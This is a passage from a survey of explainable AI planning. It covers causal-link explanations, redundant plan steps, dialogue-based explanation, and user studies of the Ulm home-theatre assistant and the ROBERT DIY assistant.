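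As a compromise, the greedy method tests a step by deleting it, then repeatedly deleting any steps that can no longer run until all the remaining steps can. If the remaining steps still reach the goal, the deleted steps are redundant as a group. In the detour, deleting the walk to the lobby makes the return trip impossible, so the program deletes the return trip too, which leaves the original plan.

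The outcome can depend on where the program starts. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an abstract example, restated here with lamps. Three lamps are off, and the goal is to have them all on. The plan turns on lamps 1 and 2 with a shared switch, turns both off again, and then turns on lamps 1, 3 and 2 separately. The first two steps cancel out, and a program that deletes them is left with three steps, none of which it can remove. But the shared switch and the switch for lamp 3 would have been enough, and in that shorter plan the shared switch is essential.

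Unneeded steps are harder still to identify in plans that leave some of the order open. If the order is fixed, a program can test whether a given step can be removed by running through the rest of the plan once. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, prove that this question is NP-complete for a partially ordered plan, even for a single step, if the program may add ordering constraints afterwards to repair the plan. In their example, one step supplies two facts that other steps could supply instead, but only if those steps follow an order that the plan left open. If the program may not add constraints, the test is easy, but it will often make a removable step look necessary.

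### Removing redundant steps in practice

Salerno and colleagues look for the cheapest selection of a plan's steps that still works in the original order and contains nothing redundant. They turn this search into a planning problem of its own. The planner goes through the old plan one position at a time, and at each position either executes the step at its usual cost or skips it for free. The cheapest solution to the new problem is the selection they want. (Steps that cost nothing would break this rule, so they give each of them a small cost and scale up the others.)

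The planner needn't consider skipping a step if a quick test has already shown that every working selection includes it. Med and Chrpa (2022) introduced this idea in *On Speeding Up Methods for Identifying Redundant Actions in Plans* and called such a step a plan action landmark. "Irremovable" is a clearer name, because the step only has to occur in every working selection from this one plan, not in every plan. Finding all the irremovable steps is hard in general, but Salerno and colleagues extended Med and Chrpa's test so that it quickly finds most of them.

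The simple form of the test starts from the parcel plan's goals. Only step 7 makes *parcel in office* true, so step 7 is irremovable. Each fact that step 7 requires has only one possible producer before it, so those producers are irremovable too. Repeating this argument shows that steps 1 to 7 are all irremovable. The test cannot resolve *door locked*, because the door was locked at the start and step 9 is only one of two possible producers.

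The extended test also accounts for the facts that irremovable steps make false. Unlocking the door is irremovable and makes *door locked* false, and only step 9 restores it. Entering the office makes *robot at door* false, and only step 8 restores it in time to lock the door. All nine steps are therefore irremovable, which proves that the plan is perfectly justified. If the plan contained the detour, the test would leave the detour's two steps unmarked, and the planner would only have to check whether those can be removed.

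Salerno and colleagues tried their method on 700 plans by five planners, for problems from international planning competitions. On average, about 4% of the steps were redundant in plans by two of the planners, 12% in plans by a third and almost 23% in plans by a fourth. For one set of problems about organising a hike, more than half of the steps in the fourth planner's plans were redundant. With limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per plan, the program found the lowest-cost selection for 688 of the 700 plans. An earlier method, which translates the problem into a logical formula, did so for 687 but was usually slower. The extended test showed that more than 86% of the steps were irremovable, while the simple form showed this for 58%.

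These planners were all built or configured to find any plan as fast as possible. If every action has a positive cost, a planner that finds the lowest-cost plan leaves no steps to remove, so the percentages don't apply to every assistant. The kind of redundant step matters more for explanation. Only 0.7% of all steps produced nothing that a useful later step or the goal could use, so a program that checked only for such steps would miss most of the redundancy.

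The share of obviously useless steps rises when someone reuses a plan for fewer goals. It rose to 41% when Salerno and colleagues kept only a quarter of the original goals.

### A chain made to order

A program can also create a causal chain where there was no reason for one. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer questions about a plan by producing an alternative that does what the user suggests. In their example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, must bring two pallets to shelves 6 and 1. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can put a pallet there. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the program makes that action compulsory and plans again.

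In the new plan, Tom walks to shelf 4, sets it up, walks back and then carries on as before. The plan takes about 23 time units, and the original takes 20. Nobody uses shelf 4, so setting it up has no chain to the goal, and Tom could leave it out. The walk there has a chain, because Tom has to be at shelf 4 to walk back. Without the set-up, the two walks would be a detour like the one in the parcel plan.

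Krarup and colleagues expect users to want their suggestion to make a difference, so they also describe a stricter version that requires a causal chain from the suggested action to a goal. This version tracks the chain by adding a marked copy of every fact the suggested action produces. Later actions that rely on a marked fact also produce marked facts, and the plan counts as a solution only if at least one goal ends up marked.

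The planner met this requirement in a way the user probably didn't have in mind. Tom sets up shelf 4, brings a pallet there, unloads it, immediately reloads it and takes it to shelf 6. The plan now takes 29 time units. Each part of the chain is real, since Tom can't unload the pallet at shelf 4 without setting up the shelf, and can't reload it there without having unloaded it. But as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge, Tom could skip the set-up, unloading and reloading together. They expect that finding a plan in which the suggested action is necessary, if one exists, would take a much longer search.

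### What an explainer can truthfully say

Each of the four claims supports a different answer to the user:

| What the program has established | What it can say |
|---|---|
| The step has a chain to the goal | "This step gives you a key, and locking the door takes a key." |
| The plan fails without this step alone | "If you skip only this step, the rest of the plan won't work." |
| The step is irremovable | "This plan won't work without this step, whatever else you leave out." |
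| The step is a landmark | "There is no way to do this job without this step." |

The first answer is true of the spare key, but most people would take it to mean that they would otherwise have no key. The program can avoid this misunderstanding with little computation by checking whether the plan still works without the step, at least if the order of the steps is fixed. To support the last answer, it has to make the action unavailable and show that no other plan reaches the goal. When Fox and colleagues did this with Rover0's sampling action, the planner found another plan, so the action was not a landmark.

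Olz and Bercher consider explanations by causal chain "of doubtful use" for redundant steps, and recommend removing such steps first so that users never ask about them. This is good advice for a plan that nobody has started. Once a plan is perfectly justified, none of its steps can be removed, and the description by Seegebarth and colleagues becomes true. The results of Salerno and colleagues suggest that removing redundant steps is usually practical.

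A step is redundant only relative to the goals and actions in the model. A person might want a spare key in case the first one breaks, but if the model doesn't include that possibility, a planner would treat the spare as useless. Krarup and colleagues note that the formal goal may not capture everything the user cares about. It is safer to show the user which steps the program would drop than to delete them silently.

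Hybrid plans need a further check because a solution must also follow from the original tasks through the available methods. If the method for "fetch key" included signing a register, that step might have no causal link to anything. A program that checked only preconditions and effects would then delete it, and the plan would no longer follow from the original tasks through those methods.

Removing unneeded steps also comes too late if the robot has already made the detour and the user asks why it went back to the lobby. The program could output a valid causal chain, but the honest answer is that the trip was unnecessary. To give that answer, the program has to keep both the original plan and the reduced one.

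## Which of the many true explanations should the user get?

Someone watching the robot in the parcel plan might ask why it takes the key. Five causal chains lead from that step to the goals, and all of them are correct.

| Causal chain from "take key" | What it would tell the user |
|---|---|
| lock → *door locked* | The robot needs the key to lock the door. |
| unlock → lock → *door locked* | It needs the key to unlock the door so that it can lock it. |
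| unlock → leave → lock → *door locked* | It needs the key to unlock the door so that it can leave the office and lock up. |
| unlock → enter → put down parcel → *parcel in office* | It needs the key to unlock the door, go in and put down the parcel. |
| unlock → enter → leave → lock → *door locked* | It needs the key to unlock the door, go in, come out again and lock up. |

A program that always chose the shortest chain would reply that the robot needs the key to lock the door. But the door is locked at the start, so the user might wonder why the robot doesn't leave it locked. The longest chain describes the robot walking into the office and out again for no apparent reason. Only one chain mentions the parcel, and it is neither the shortest nor the longest. A person would probably combine two of the five chains and say that the robot needs the key to get the parcel into the office and to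 lock the door afterwards.

### Why the number of chains grows so fast

To count the chains from a step, a program adds up the chains from every step it provides a fact for, plus one for each goal fact it achieves:

N(s) = g(s) + Σ N(t)

Here g(s) is the number of goal facts that step s achieves, and the sum runs over all causal links from s to a later step t. Unlocking the door provides a fact for entering (two chains), leaving (one) and locking (one), so it has four chains. Taking the key provides a fact for unlocking (four) and for locking (one), so it has five.

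These sums can grow exponentially with the distance from the goal. Suppose every step provided one fact for each of the next two steps, with the goal counting as the last step. The step just before the goal would have 1 chain, and the steps before that would have 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number being the sum of the previous two. The twentieth step back from the goal would have 10,946 chains and the thirtieth more than 1.3 million. In a hybrid plan, steps are also linked through the abstract tasks they belong to, which adds more routes. Seegebarth and colleagues found 8,147 explanations for a single step in one such plan.

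A program can count the chains quickly even when there are too many to list, and it can choose one just as quickly if every link has a penalty, though deciding what to penalise is hard. A link might get a penalty for mentioning an unfamiliar step, for example. The program can then work backwards from the goal and, for each step, keep only the chain with the lowest total penalty.

### What might make one explanation better than another

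Seegebarth and colleagues suggest several criteria. The most obvious is length, which they see as a trade-off because a longer explanation contains more information but may overburden the user. The medium also matters, since speech, written text and graphics can convey different amounts of detail.

Other criteria depend on what the explanation mentions. Steps the user has never seen may be confusing, while familiar ones may help. Steps also differ in how critical they are to the mission. The level of abstraction should suit the user's experience. Someone who has often taken pictures with their phone only needs to hear "obtain a picture", without the instructions for entering camera mode and pressing the right buttons. Seegebarth and colleagues think the modeler could easily add all this information to the planning model.

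In the parcel plan, importance is the most useful of these criteria. If the model ranks delivering the parcel above locking the door, only one of the five chains ends in the more important goal, and it is the one most people would expect. For a security guard, the ranking might be reversed. Choosing by length would give a different chain, and Seegebarth and colleagues do not say how to weigh the criteria against each other. They did not test any of the criteria and left user studies to later work.

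The user's question can also do some of the selecting. "Why does the robot need a key to deliver a parcel?" names a goal and so rules out the four chains that end with a locked door. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses questions as filters in a more systematic way. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and an agent of this kind chooses among ready-made ways of reaching its goals. In his example, the agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons:

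- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine in her office, was out.
- It ranks its own card above a colleague's.
- It ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop.

If the user instead asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two reasons remain. The agent had its own card, and it ranks that card above a colleague's. The program omits the other reasons because they would apply equally to a colleague's card. If the user names no alternative, the program considers every alternative it recognises and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them.

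Winikoff also tested the answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers, and that these led to higher trust and a stronger feeling of understanding. But explaining had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, which suggests that a poor selection can do harm. The agent's reasons are not causal chains, so the result may not apply to explanations that use causal chains.

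### Skipping what the user already knows

A program can also shorten a chain by leaving out links that the user already knows. For most people, "the robot takes the key to get the parcel into the office" is enough, because they can fill in the unlocking and entering. But the shortened version is no longer a proof, and someone who can't fill the gap can't check it.

Skipping links can turn a true explanation into a false one. Unlocking the door makes it possible to lock it, and locking it achieves the goal *door locked*. Without the locking step, the explanation would be that the robot unlocks the door to have it locked. Lindner and Olz give a similar example in which a robot serves the only coke in a fridge and then puts in a new one. The shortened explanation would be that serving the coke results in coke being in the fridge.

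The program could catch both cases by checking whether the first step of a chain makes the final fact false, and not joining the two ends if it does. But Lindner and Olz leave open which shortcuts are acceptable in general. If the plan has a suitable hierarchy, moving up to an abstract task, such as "obtain a picture", is safer because the program can still prove that task's causal relations.

### When two steps provide the same fact

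So far, each fact had one producer, and the program had to choose among the fact's uses. The opposite problem, called overdetermination, arises when several steps provide the same fact and one would be enough. The spare key in the previous section was a simple case, since the robot could leave it on its hook.

Lindner and Olz describe a case in which every action in the robot's plan is necessary. A person orders coffee with water, which gives the robot three goals: *drink served*, *coffee served* and *water served*. Serving the coffee achieves *drink served* and *coffee served*, and serving the water achieves *drink served* and *water served*. The robot could therefore say that it served the coffee so that the person would have a drink, or that it served the water for the same reason. Most people would find the explanation about the coffee more natural, but the causal links give no reason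 to prefer it.

The order of the steps does not help either. A backward search selects whichever drink the robot served last, but the planner's choice of order was arbitrary. Lindner and Olz think the robot would need broader knowledge of the world, such as the custom of serving water on the side with coffee but not the reverse. Without such knowledge, the robot could leave out purposes and say only that both steps result in the person having a drink. They note that people may then be less inclined to see the robot as acting competently and with intent, and they leave the problem open.

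A program that has to justify only one step can often avoid choosing among true explanations by citing a fact that no other step provides. For example, it can say that the robot serves the coffee because the person ordered coffee. If every step in a plan is necessary, each one provides at least one such fact, since the plan would otherwise work without it. But the program has to choose again if the user asks which step was meant to provide the drink.

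Choosing an explanation is harder when a plan involves quantities, because several steps may contribute to a total. *Causal Link Semantics for Narrative Planning Using Numeric Fluents* (Farrell and Ware, 2017) studies this problem in story-planning programs, which use causal links to track why characters act. In one story, a painter sells three landscapes for $100 each and then buys a television for $300. Only the third sale brings her total to $300, but she couldn't have bought the television without the other two. If she had painted ten landscapes, it would be unclear which ones she painted for the television.

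Farrell and Ware tested ten rules for drawing the links against people's own judgments. They recruited 78 people online, who read seven stories about the painter, Jessica, and said whether she painted each picture to buy a television, to pay her bills, for both reasons or for neither. After they removed unreliable responses, 20 participants were left. Agreement among them was weak, at 0.283 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For most questions, though, at least one answer was significantly more popular than chance would predict.

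Two rules matched the popular answers best. Farrell and Ware chose the one that left fewer of Jessica's actions unexplained. That rule adds up her earnings backward from the purchase until they cover the price, and excludes any picture she painted when she already had enough money.

The study can't show whether people naturally think in causal links, because Farrell and Ware excluded anyone whose answers about a control story did not match the causal links. In that story, a character takes a key and later opens a locked chest with it. The remaining participants had therefore interpreted a simple plan as a planner would, but they still disagreed about the money.

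### Letting the user question each premise

A program can give a short answer and let the user ask for more, instead of choosing one explanation in advance. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) builds such answers from argument schemes, which are templates with premises, a conclusion and critical questions that the user can ask to challenge the premises.

In this early version, the argument for an action concludes that the robot *should* carry it out. Its premises are that the action's preconditions hold, that the action leads to a certain state, that a goal holds in that state and that the action achieves this goal. This template fits locking the door but not taking the key, which achieves no goal by itself.

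A year later, *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) dropped the premises about goals. The argument for an action now has one premise, that the action's preconditions hold, and concludes that the robot *can* carry it out. Further schemes explain how a state comes about, how an action achieves a goal and why the whole plan is a solution. With four critical questions, the user can ask whether the plan can be a solution, the robot can execute an action, a state can come about and the plan can achieve a goal.

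A conversation about the parcel plan would begin with the user asking whether the plan is a solution. The program goes through all nine steps and shows that both goals hold at the end. If the user doubts that the robot can lock the door, the program replies that the robot is at the door, has the key and has unlocked the door, so all three preconditions hold. The user can then ask how that state came about, and the program replies that the robot has just left the office, which put it back at the door. If the user has no more questions, the conversation ends and the explanation counts as acceptable.

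If someone deleted "take key" from the plan, the program could not show that the robot can unlock the door, and the conversation would end with the verdict that the plan is invalid. Mahesar and Parsons prove that every conversation ends, because a plan has finitely many parts and the user may ask each question only once about each part. They also prove that the argument for the plan withstands every critical question exactly when the plan is valid.

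These questions are better suited to checking that a plan works than to finding out what a step is for. If the user asks about taking the key, the program replies that the robot is at the cabinet and the key is inside, so the robot can take it. The state arguments also go back only one step at a time. A user who starts from locking the door and follows each answer back needs eleven more questions to learn that the robot got the key in step 3, whereas a causal link connects the two steps directly. (The user could jump to the right state from the summary of the plan, but would have to know where to look.)

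A program could hold the same kind of conversation using causal links. If the user asked about the key, the program would answer that the robot needs it to unlock the door and later to lock it. If the user then asked why the robot unlocks the door, the program would have three links to choose from, and the questions could continue in this way towards the goal. The program would never have to choose among whole chains, because the user's questions would pick out a route. Every answer would be a link in the plan.

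Collins, in *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans*, combines argument schemes with a plan's causal structure. (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems.) In her example, two robots deliver four packages in a warehouse, and one robot fails to pick up a package. The program traces what depended on that step and finds that the fault affects only one delivery. It can then produce an argument for or against sending a person to fix the robot, and shorten that argument to its deciding premise. Because the causal structure of a large plan soon becomes unwieldy on a screen, Collins proposes showing only the part relevant to the user's question.

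### Do people know what to ask?

Mahesar and Parsons call an explanation acceptable if it would satisfy an ideally rational user, who believes only the facts in the planning model and accepts every argument that withstands the objections to it. They did not test whether real users are satisfied. Collins tested how fast her program runs and left user studies for later. *Argument-Based Plan Explanation* (Oren, van Deemter and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes a prototype that explains plans to non-technical users through dialogue, text and graphics.

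In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared their model of explanatory dialogue with 101 dialogues between 14 participants and an artificial agent, and found that it fit them closely. The model isn't specific to plans, and accurately describing how people ask for explanations doesn't show that the answers help them.

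Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, studied conversations about plans, although their program explains why goals conflict, not what a step is for. In a pilot study, people without special training often struggled to come up with questions. They asked only a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. The researchers therefore added a component that suggests questions. This makes it easier to start a conversation, but to choose which questions to suggest, the program again has to estimate what the user would find worth knowing.

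## How do assembly assistants explain their instructions, and does it help?

Researchers at Ulm University built two assistants that guide people through practical work, and tested both on volunteers. One helps users wire up a home theatre and can justify each instruction with a causal chain. The other, ROBERT, helps beginners with do-it-yourself projects and mainly explains tools and materials. Only the home theatre study compared people who received plan explanations with people who didn't. It found no benefit, though its design would have made one hard to detect.

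### How the home theatre assistant represents a signal

The user wants to watch satellite television and Blu-ray discs, and has a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier, a television, and assorted cables and adapters. An expert would find these easy to connect, but the number of sockets on the back of the amplifier could bewilder a novice.

Bercher and colleagues describe every device and cable as hardware with ports. For each port, they record whether signals go in or out, whether it is free, whether it is male or female, and what it can carry. An HDMI port carries sound and picture together, while a cinch (RCA) port carries only one of the two.

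The fact HASVIDEO(x, y) means the video signal from device y has reached hardware x. HASVIDEO(BLURAY, BLURAY) is true from the start because the Blu-ray player produces its own signal. One goal is HASVIDEO(TV, BLURAY). Naming the source lets the planner distinguish the player's video signal from the satellite receiver's. Similar facts cover sound.

Each executable step connects two pieces of hardware. Both ports must be free and compatible, and one side must already have a signal, which the step passes on to the other side. In the setup that the researchers used for their study, the Blu-ray player's picture reaches the television in five steps:

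| Step | Precondition | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Plug adapter into Blu-ray player | HASVIDEO(BLURAY, BLURAY) | HASVIDEO(ADAPTER, BLURAY) |
| Plug HDMI-to-DVI cable into adapter | HASVIDEO(ADAPTER, BLURAY) | HASVIDEO(DVI-CABLE, BLURAY) |
| Plug HDMI-to-DVI cable into amplifier | HASVIDEO(DVI-CABLE, BLURAY) | HASVIDEO(AMPLIFIER, BLURAY) |
| Plug cinch cable into amplifier | HASVIDEO(AMPLIFIER, BLURAY) | HASVIDEO(CINCH-CABLE, BLURAY) |
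| Plug cinch cable into television | HASVIDEO(CINCH-CABLE, BLURAY) | HASVIDEO(TV, BLURAY) |

Each step produces the fact that the next one needs, and the last step achieves the goal. The causal chain therefore follows the signal's path, which makes this domain unusually well suited to causal explanations. If the user asks why they should plug the adapter into the player, the program can follow five links to the picture on the television.

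Because of the rule about signals, the model requires you to plug in the end of a cable nearer the source first, since otherwise there would be no signal to pass on. If a user asked why the cinch cable has to go into the amplifier before the television, the program could prove that order from a causal link, even though a real cable works whichever end you plug in first.

### What happens when the user asks why

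The planner sends each finished plan to two components at once. One supervises its execution and the other generates explanations, so the explanation component already has the plan when a question arrives. The execution component picks the next step and passes it to a dialogue manager, which turns it into one or more screens. An interaction manager then selects the text, speech and pictures.

When the user asks "why?", the dialogue manager passes the question to the explanation component, which uses the axioms described earlier to search for a proof that the step is necessary. The component returns the proof to the dialogue manager, and the answer reaches the user the same way an instruction does.

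*A Planning-Based Assistance System for Setting Up a Home Theater* (Bercher, Richter and colleagues, 2015) describes a mobile version of the system in which each instruction has a large X beside it. Touching the X opens a menu with two entries, "The cable is broken!" and "Why should I do this?" In the paper's example, the user has to plug a SCART-to-cinch cable into the amplifier. (SCART is an older European connector for sound and picture.) When the user asks why, the program replies that the cable carries the sound from the satellite receiver to the amplifier.

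That answer covers only part of the signal's route. For a similar step, Bercher and colleagues give a longer answer that uses abstract tasks. They explain that plugging in the cable is part of connecting the Blu-ray player to the amplifier. This gives the amplifier a sound signal, which the user needs to connect the amplifier to the television, and that connection achieves the goal. In their study, the researchers used a third style, which names every cable and adapter along the way. The study did not compare the three styles.

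### After a cable breaks

If the user reports that an HDMI cable is broken, the program marks the cable as unusable and, if a later step depended on it, requests a new plan from the planner.

The new plan must begin with the steps the user has already carried out, in the same order. One reason is that a hybrid plan must still follow from the original abstract tasks, and the completed steps may be essential for that. The plan then has an artificial step with no preconditions, whose effects are the unexpected changes. The planner looks for a way to reach the goal from there.

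Bercher and colleagues expect the new plan to be more complicated than the old one, because adapters and adapter cables have to replace the missing cable. A user who suddenly receives a longer list of instructions may be confused and trust the system less. The risk would be greater if the system detected faults by itself, for example with a camera, because the user would have no warning of the change. The researchers therefore regard explanations as critical in these situations.

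The size of the change matters too. A planner that starts from scratch may return a plan that has nothing in common with the old one, even if a small change would have been enough. Bercher and colleagues also describe a repair method that repeats the planner's earlier decisions and departs from them only where the fault requires it.

But a causal chain covers only part of what a user is likely to ask after a repair. If the new plan includes an adapter, the chain shows that the adapter carries the picture towards the television. The broken cable does not appear in the chain, because no step in the new plan depends on the cable being broken. Someone who asks "Why do I need an adapter now?" wants to know that the direct connection failed. The program has this information as an effect of the artificial step, but the program would have to compare the new plan with the old one to use the information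 in an answer.

The completed steps raise a similar problem because they remain in the new plan even if nothing depends on them any longer. The user may have spent several minutes running a cable that the new plan doesn't use, and only the old plan contains the reason for that step.

The prototype could not recover from every fault. The model had no action for unplugging a cable, so a port stayed occupied once the user plugged something into it. The planner might therefore find no solution, even though a person could pull out the cable and try another. The mobile version accepted only reports of broken cables.

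An unexpected change might also achieve the goal early without breaking any causal link. The program would then carry on with steps it no longer needed, unless it made a new plan after every surprise. Bercher and colleagues see an argument for doing so when time allows, but worry that users would be confused if the program abandoned a plan that seemed to be working. They suggest an empirical study to settle the question.

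### Putting the steps in a sensible order

A plan can be correct and still seem odd to the person carrying it out. Bercher (2017), in *Hybrid Planning*, gives the example of a cable with one plug at one end and separate sound and picture plugs at the other. Each plug has its own step, so a correct plan could have the user connect the sound, wire a different device, and then come back to connect the picture, though few people would do it that way.

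Besides the two earlier rules, which keep steps together if they share an abstract task or a causal link, the researchers suggest grouping steps that involve the same objects. This third rule is enough to keep the forked cable's steps together, because they all involve that cable. But the rules can conflict. Grouping steps by device would have the user finish all the connections on the amplifier before moving on, while following the causal links would take the user along one signal's route from player to television. The 2014 prototype followed the signal, using a rule written specifically for home theatres. After a step that helped carry the picture from the satellite receiver to the television, the program gave priority to other steps on that route.

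All three general rules depend on how the planning model is written. Grouping by object requires actions that name the objects they involve, and grouping by abstract task requires an informative task hierarchy.

Bercher and colleagues see a good order of instructions as a way to prevent questions. This is plausible for the home theatre, because a user who follows one signal from device to device can see what each connection is for. But everyone in the user study saw the same sequence, so the study did not test whether one order is easier to follow than another. In *Towards a Companion System Incorporating Human Planning Behavior*, Leichtmann, Bercher and colleagues later began an exploratory study of how people make plans.

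### The home theatre study

Bercher and colleagues tested the explanations with 59 people, randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone had to connect the four devices, following instructions that included written and spoken text and photographs with the relevant ports highlighted. To give everyone the same experience, the researchers replaced the assistant with a slide show that looked interactive but followed a fixed course.

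The 29 people in the control group received only the instructions. The other 30 also saw explanations at two fixed points, without asking for them. The longer of the two explanations gave the purpose of the step, sending the Blu-ray player's picture to the television, and then listed the adapter and cables between the two devices.

Afterwards, the participants rated how certain they were that their setup met the requirements. They also answered questions about trust, usefulness and other aspects of the system, and the researchers added up these answers to get an overall rating.

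| Average (standard deviation) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the setup, out of 5 | 4.66 (0.55) | 4.50 (0.82) |
| Overall rating, out of 30 | 27.4 (2.6) | 25.8 (4.4) |

The researchers had expected explanations to increase confidence. Both averages were lower with explanations, but neither difference was statistically significant. (Bercher's dissertation at one point gives the difference in confidence the wrong way round.)

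The result does not rule out a small effect in either direction. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on confidence runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about a fifth of a point. Explanations also had little room to raise confidence, because the control group's average was already only 0.34 points below the maximum.

Some participants said they were certain even though they had forgotten to connect some of the cables, so high confidence was not always a good sign. A useful explanation might have made these people less confident by showing them what was missing, which would have counted against the explanation in this study.

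Bercher and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Mistakes carried little risk, because anyone in doubt could switch on the devices and see whether they worked. People may therefore have found it annoying to be pushed to think about whether the setup was correct. The explanations may also have unsettled them by making them suspect that the experimenters were trying to fool them.

The participants' comments fit the view that the interruption was a bigger problem than the content. Some people liked being able to skip the explanations by clicking "next", which the researchers had not intended. Others wanted the explanation before the instruction, not after it. Only five comments were about the quality of the explanations. Four were positive, and one was a complaint about the technical names of the cables. Most participants disliked the synthetic voice that read out the instructions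 and explanations.

The study's main limitation is that it could not test explanations given on request. The researchers showed explanations without being asked so that they could choose at random who received one. If users had been free to ask, those who did would probably have differed from those who didn't, for example by being less sure of themselves. Researchers could avoid this problem in a future study by choosing at random who gets a "why?" button. They would then be measuring the effect of being able to ask, and people who already understood a step wouldn't have to read about it.

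The slide show also didn't include a broken cable or a repaired plan, so it left out the situation where the researchers expected explanations to matter most. The questionnaire recorded how people felt about the setup, but not whether they could say what a particular cable was for.

Both groups liked the assistant, rating it 26.6 out of 30 on average. People who doubted that they could have managed with the device manuals alone gave it higher ratings. Participants liked the photographs most. Bercher and colleagues conclude that explanations appear to be important and beneficial, but that designers should think carefully before showing them unasked. The study's figures support this warning better than the claimed benefit, which rests on a few favourable comments.

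### ROBERT explains tools and materials

ROBERT is named after the tool manufacturer Robert Bosch GmbH, which developed it with Ulm University. Its standard example is a wooden key rack. Behnke, Schiller and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Instructing Novice Users on How to Use Tools in DIY Projects* that building one from a single plank takes at least 41 steps, even if the user has all the tools and materials.

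The user first selects a project and enters the tools and materials they own. A planner then works out a suitable sequence of steps, and the program shows each one on a slide with text, a picture and a video. If there is no video of the user's drill, the program selects the closest match, such as one of a generic drill.

*Alice in DIY wonderland* (Behnke, Schiller and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program also produces a short version of the plan. It repeatedly replaces a group of steps with the abstract task they came from, beginning with the most detailed steps, until fewer than seven tasks remain. For the key rack, four remain: saw the plank in two, connect the boards, attach two hangers and attach four hooks. These tasks form a progress bar at the top of the screen, with the current one highlighted, so the user can always see which larger task a step belongs to. Belonging to a larger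 task is one of the two kinds of reason in the proofs described earlier.

ROBERT does not recognise questions about what a step is for. Its planner returns the steps and the tasks they came from, but no causal links, although a program could recover these from the finished plan. Users can ask ROBERT to start a plan or make one more or less detailed, and they can ask what an object is, what it looks like and whether it is available. The project's slides, *Do it yourself, but not alone* (2020), similarly list questions about how tools differ and which settings a task needs.

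The answers come from an ontology, which stores facts about kinds of objects in a structured form so that a program can draw conclusions from them. For example, a user may wonder why the instructions don't include drilling a hole before driving a 3 mm screw into a piece of spruce. The ontology contains the facts that spruce is a softwood, that a 3 mm screw counts as small, and that small screws can go into softwood without a hole. The program combines these facts into a proof and converts it into text.

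A causal chain could not answer this question, because it starts from a step in the plan and the user is asking about a step that isn't there. The two methods would work well together, and Bercher and colleagues also suggest combining them. If the wood were harder and the plan included drilling, a causal link would show that the user drills the hole in order to drive in the screw, and the ontology would show why that screw needs a hole in that wood.

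A causal chain alone would not include the danger behind ROBERT's safety rules. For example, the planning model requires the user to remove the battery before changing a saw blade, because the saw might start. The precondition enforces this rule but does not include the reason for it. An explanation based on the causal chain would therefore be only that the user removes the battery in order to change the blade, even though the user can see that the blade would come out with the battery attached.

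ROBERT's text about the spruce has five sentences, including the statement that a 3 mm screw is a screw with a diameter of 3 mm. The program already omits inferences that its designers consider trivial. Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that some of what remains may seem too obvious to the user even though the proof requires it.

### Testing ROBERT

In the first study, 18 beginners built the key rack. Thirteen used ROBERT with descriptions of tools and materials, videos and voice control. The other five used a basic version with only texts and pictures, which gave no help with preparing or operating the tools. The researchers had switched off the generated explanations, so the study provides no evidence about explanations like the one about spruce.

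| Average rating, out of 5 | Full version (13 people) | Basic version (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.13 | 3.80 |
| Predictability and transparency | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Competence | 3.74 | 4.07 |
| Usefulness and understandability | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| Overall | 3.85 | 4.00 |

With only five people in one group, differences of this size mean little. All five finished in time, compared with ten of the 13 who used the full version, but this could easily be due to chance too. One question asked whether the app always made clear what each instruction was for, which is close to what a plan explanation should achieve. But Behnke and colleagues report only the average across the six questions on usefulness and understandability, including this one.

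The clearest difference was that people prepared the electric jigsaw significantly faster with the full version. Some users of the basic version lost time by making mistakes, such as inserting the blade the wrong way round. This shows that detailed instructions help with an unfamiliar tool, but it does not show that explaining the reasons for them helps. Participants largely agreed that they had learned something, with an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. Some complained that the information was too obvious, while others struggled with the jargon.

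This version assumed that the user completed every step successfully and, unlike the home theatre assistant, could not repair a plan. *New Developments for ROBERT* (Behnke, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that can change the plan at the user's request. The program translates the request into a logical condition on the plan and then plans again. If the user's requests contradict each other, it drops the oldest ones first.

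The researchers tested this feature in a second study with 32 beginners. Participants first said whether they preferred a handsaw or an electric jigsaw. An experimenter controlling the program remotely then made the first plan use the other saw. The researchers excluded two people who ignored the instructions and used the saw they preferred, and one who received the preferred saw by mistake. Of the remaining 29 participants, 19 used a button to change the plan. Those 19 rated the importance of being able to adapt the instructions at 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.7 among those who kept the original plan.

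For a preference like this, changing the plan is more useful than explaining it. By default, the planner usually chooses the handsaw over the jigsaw because the handsaw needs no setup, which makes the plan shorter. A causal chain would show only that the user has to saw the plank to get two boards, which is true with either saw.

The second study also tested unrequested help. Half of the participants used a drill with motion sensors that let the program recognise activities such as drilling and changing the battery. The program then asked whether the step had gone well and, if not, offered a video. It also offered help after three minutes of inactivity. Questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between people who received these messages and people who didn't, with overall ratings of 3.13 and 3.20 out of 5.

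Overall, participants rated this version 3.17, while those in the first study rated the earlier version 3.89. Behnke and colleagues suspect that the rating was lower partly because the experiment deliberately started people off with the saw they didn't want.

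## How is a symbolic plan turned into readable text?

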